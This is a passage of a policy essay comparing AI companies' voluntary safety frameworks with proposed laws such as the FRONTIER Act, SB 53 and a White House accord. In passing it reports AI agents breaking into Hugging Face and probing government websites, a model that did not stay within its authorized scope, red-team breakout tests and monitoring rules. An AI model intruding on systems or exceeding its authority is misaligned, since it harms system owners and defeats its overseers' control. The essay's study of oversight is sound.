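| Threshold | Set their own and revise them at will | A benefit-risk test for very large developers (FRONTIER Act) | A limit that someone else sets |
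| Publish | Issue system cards for most major models; Anthropic also issues risk reports | A report on every new frontier model (FRONTIER Act); a risk report every six months (Anthropic's proposal) | An unredacted copy for a government agency |
| Report incidents | Mostly disclose them when they choose | Reports within 72 hours (FRONTIER Act) or 15 days (Anthropic's proposal) | A fixed deadline for telling a government about every serious incident |
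| Outside evaluation | Invite evaluators, usually on the company's terms | Audits and licensed assessors (FRONTIER Act); a published outside review (Anthropic's proposal) | An evaluator that the company does not choose |
| Stop | Pause or hold back models on their own judgment | Emergency orders (FRONTIER Act); court-ordered bans (an option in Anthropic's proposal) | To let an outsider decide when a pause starts or ends |

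Companies already do a version of nearly everything in the third column. The right-hand column mostly concerns who makes the decisions, and the proposals would take only some of those decisions away from the companies. For example, a very large developer would still choose its own assessor under the FRONTIER Act.

The proposed duties differ most clearly from voluntary frameworks on outside review, where Anthropic proposes a stricter rule for the industry than it has so far accepted for itself. Its proposal would have an outside evaluator review every covered developer's risk reports. Its own policy requires a full external review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic's trust can also request a review at any time, and the company says it is working toward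 regular reviews.

### Where the companies go further

In other respects, the companies' own rules are stricter than the proposals. Anthropic's policy calls for a yearly outside compliance audit, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The June proposal would replace that audit with a certificate from the developer.

Under its voluntary framework, Anthropic would also publish some risk analyses of internal models sooner than the proposed laws would require. If it concluded that a model it had started using internally posed much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it had already analyzed publicly, it would publish an analysis within 30 days. Under Anthropic's own proposal, the public might wait six months for the next risk report, and the FRONTIER Act would not require the developer to report publicly.

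Companies sometimes argue that a risky model adds little danger because rivals sell similar ones. If such an argument plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to proceed, the policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report, and Anthropic must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. None of the American proposals has a comparable rule.

OpenAI has gone further than the proposals in making testing itself safe, which is where they are weakest. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company rebuilt its research systems and concluded that it should train frontier models with no live internet access (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). Teams of its strongest models regularly try to break out to help OpenAI find holes in the system. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026),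 the company aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work.

These are good rules, and a legislature could copy most of them. But OpenAI adopted them after an attack on another company and could relax them without anyone's approval.

### The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped

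Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Under a similar rule in the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy a model only if its capabilities were well below the relevant threshold or the required safeguards were ready.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this pledge with a narrower one. It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, it said, the others would set the pace of development and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

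The new commitment depends on what competitors are doing. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that crosses its automated-research threshold and cannot yet show that the model is safe:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety, it must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.
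- If one competitor is close behind and careless, the policy does not require any delay.

The last situation is the most dangerous and probably the most likely. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic would rarely have the evidence that the other two situations require, as it concedes. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company's judgment.

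Anthropic has a strong argument that a pause by one company may do little good if four others carry on. But a pledge offers little protection if it applies only when it is easy to keep. The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic made in Seoul in 2024, which had no exception for competition.

Anthropic dropped the pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law appears to have made no difference. Just before it took effect, Anthropic had written that the law would ensure that companies' safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly". But Anthropic explained in the same announcement that its legal commitments would be in a new Frontier Compliance Framework, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. California could therefore enforce the pledge only if the new framework repeated it. Even then, SB 53 would have let Anthropic remove the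 pledge by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic did publish its reasons, though the law may not have required it to.

A law that set its own standard would have made more difference. The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test would apply to a very large developer whatever its safety framework promised. Under the strictest option in Anthropic's June proposal, a significant risk of catastrophe would be a violation even if a competitor's model was just as dangerous. Anthropic therefore suggested that government could hold every covered developer to a limit that Anthropic no longer accepts alone. This is consistent with its argument about competition and makes that argument look less like an excuse.

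Although it had dropped the pledge nine months earlier, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research later ones (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dario Amodei called the training delay a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger.

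The old pledge gave outsiders a published rule for judging a decision to continue, though a company can pause without having promised to. The July version of the policy contains no condition for ending this pause.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical hacking ability. By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

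In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back.

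No American statute required any of these pauses. Some of the measures followed from OpenAI's own framework, which calls for safeguards while a Critical model is being developed. If a law had bound OpenAI to that framework, a regulator could have checked whether the safeguards were ready before Astra's training continued.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is different, because the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for a model that exceeds its instructions. In August OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the current framework. A compliance auditor would probably not have objected if OpenAI had released the model in October with adequate safeguards against hacking and the other dangers the framework lists. An adequacy assessor could have objected, since a capable model that ignores limits on its authority is an obvious loss-of-control risk. A law that only enforced the framework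 would have added nothing here, because OpenAI was already more cautious than the framework required.

According to Fortune (2025), the April 2025 version of the text also let OpenAI consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. If a competitor released a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would face strong commercial pressure to follow, and the text would give it some room to do so. A statutory standard could hold both companies to the same limit.

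OpenAI can still release a model it rates Critical. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Giving defenders early access may well be sensible, because they can fix flaws before criminals find them. But OpenAI alone decided which customers to trust and how many to admit.

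### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A law that holds a company to its own safety framework will lead to disputes about what the framework requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as High in hacking ability as a precaution. The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring such a model to have extra safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving its developers, and said that OpenAI had released it without them.

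OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It was confident that it had complied with the law.

Before 2026, this would have been a dispute about a company's reputation. Under SB 53, the California attorney general can take such a case to court, although the maximum penalty would be small for OpenAI. The company's defense shows how much a developer gains from writing the rule it must follow. If a court accepts any reasonable reading of an unclear sentence, the developer can pick whichever reading suits it after the release.

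Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. A legislature could adopt the same rule for safety frameworks. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to clarify the sentence before the release or add the safeguards.

The dispute also shows the limits of enforcing promises. The two sides disagreed about what a sentence meant, and resolving that would not establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous. An adequacy assessor would instead test how long the model could work without supervision and whether it tried to deceive anyone.

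### Whether binding text becomes vaguer

If the risk of a fine leads companies to promise less, their safety frameworks should have become vaguer after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The evidence, mainly from two companies, is mixed.

Anthropic had started to loosen its policy well before the law. In October 2024 the company listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's first version (Anthropic (2026)). For example, its latest evaluations were three days late, and some didn't use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The new version allowed six months between evaluations instead of three and dropped a numerical safety margin that Anthropic could not measure.

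Anthropic said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed, worse tests, which is plausible. It also says the lapses posed minimal risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, missing a deadline by three days could have brought a fine of up to $3 million. A company facing such fines would have even more reason to choose the longer interval between tests.

The 2026 versions of Anthropic's safety policy are vaguer about what the company must achieve. Earlier versions listed the controls required at each danger level. The current one recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as one. The disclosure rules became firmer over the same period, and now require risk reports every three to six months and a public note of every redaction. Fear of fines under SB 53 can explain little of either change, because the policy is not Anthropic's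 legal document.

In July Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet the automated-research threshold's test for faster AI progress if AI was only making up for a slowdown in other areas. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, AI has doubled the pace but the model has not crossed the threshold by that test. Crossing the threshold can make an outside review of a risk report mandatory, so even a small edit to the definition can change when the company must get that review.

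SB 53 seems to have had a clearer effect on which documents companies put their commitments in. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one document for legal compliance and another for their wider ambitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official safety framework under SB 53 and is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, if made today, would depend largely on what OpenAI promises in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

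A company can therefore make ambitious public promises and break them without risking a fine, but SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI, for example, could openly depart from its Preparedness Framework but could not falsely claim to have followed it.

The law also appears to have led OpenAI to resume covering a risk it had dropped. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and manipulation from its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle them through its terms of service. Its legal document of May 2026 covers harmful manipulation again, probably because the EU Code of Practice names manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess.

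METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written to help developers comply with the Code, shows a similar effect. Between August and November 2025, after California had enacted SB 53, METR added a section on reports about the risks of internal use. The template also shows that a compliance document can be specific. One sample threshold is a model that solves, half of the time, hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. METR warns that it does not consider the template enough to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

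Companies' most specific safety promises are often ones they are free to miss. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method that finds ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward program combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reached the goal on 6 October. Few companies would publish such an uncertain goal if they could be fined for missing it.

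To avoid discouraging such goals, a legislature could exempt them from penalties if the developer clearly labels them as goals. Companies could then call everything difficult a goal, so the legislature would also need to set minimum requirements for the binding document, as the FRONTIER Act would have a federal official do.

### The White House accord

The latest alternative to legislation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

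The accord has some advantages over separate company promises. All five companies in the table above now share a set of commitments, which slightly reduces the fear that a careful company will fall behind careless competitors. The accord took effect without a vote in Congress. It also makes outside auditing a shared expectation, whereas most of the companies' own documents leave it optional.

The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that hired a friendly auditor, or ignored a critical one, would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. The government's interest in the accord could also fade under this president or the next. A company that lied about following the accord might face a consumer-protection case, but the case would punish the lie and not the danger. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, might also face a lawsuit from investors on the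 same grounds.

Amodei signed the accord but also wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he credits the accord with advocating steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has adopted. He then proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. According to Scripps News, his proposals go beyond the accord by covering models that companies use internally and by requiring tests by government or third parties.

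### Whether companies should stay in charge

Companies can act much faster than governments. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July and was enforcing new isolation rules within weeks. If an agency had started a 180-day rulemaking that day, it might not have finished until 16 January 2027. The agency would also have had to learn from OpenAI's engineers which parts of their systems had failed.

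Voluntary rules are easier to correct, too. One lapse Anthropic reported in 2024 was replacing a test named in its policy with one it considered better. Under binding rules, a change like that could count as a violation until the company updated its policy.

These are good reasons to let companies revise their methods quickly, but weaker reasons to have no law, because under any of the proposals a developer could still pause sooner or test more than the law required.

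Amodei also argues that good practices spread without being required. He says that when some recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, accepts that this happens. But it objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race toward more powerful AI, and that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate".

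Recruits and customers probably reward practices they can see, such as publishing a risk report. They are less likely to notice an expensive safeguard inside a research system. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If running them costs $1 billion a year, monitoring adds about $200 million, which a competitor that skips it can spend on a better model.

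Investors may not always punish caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its November pause. But one day's share price is weak evidence, and the pause came only days after the company's stock market debut. Investors might react very differently if a competitor used a six-month pause to take Anthropic's customers.

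Much of the case against relying on AI companies' promises comes from the companies. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its pledge. OpenAI wants international standards partly because they would solve collective-action problems (Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*). Anthropic also writes that AI companies "shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe".

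Voluntary frameworks also differ in which risks they cover. OpenAI dropped manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for it that September, and Meta's 2025 framework has no threshold for loss of control. Companies that have made no commitments, such as a new laboratory or a Chinese developer, are not covered at all. An American law would apply to a new domestic developer once it crossed the law's threshold, though it would not reach every foreign developer.
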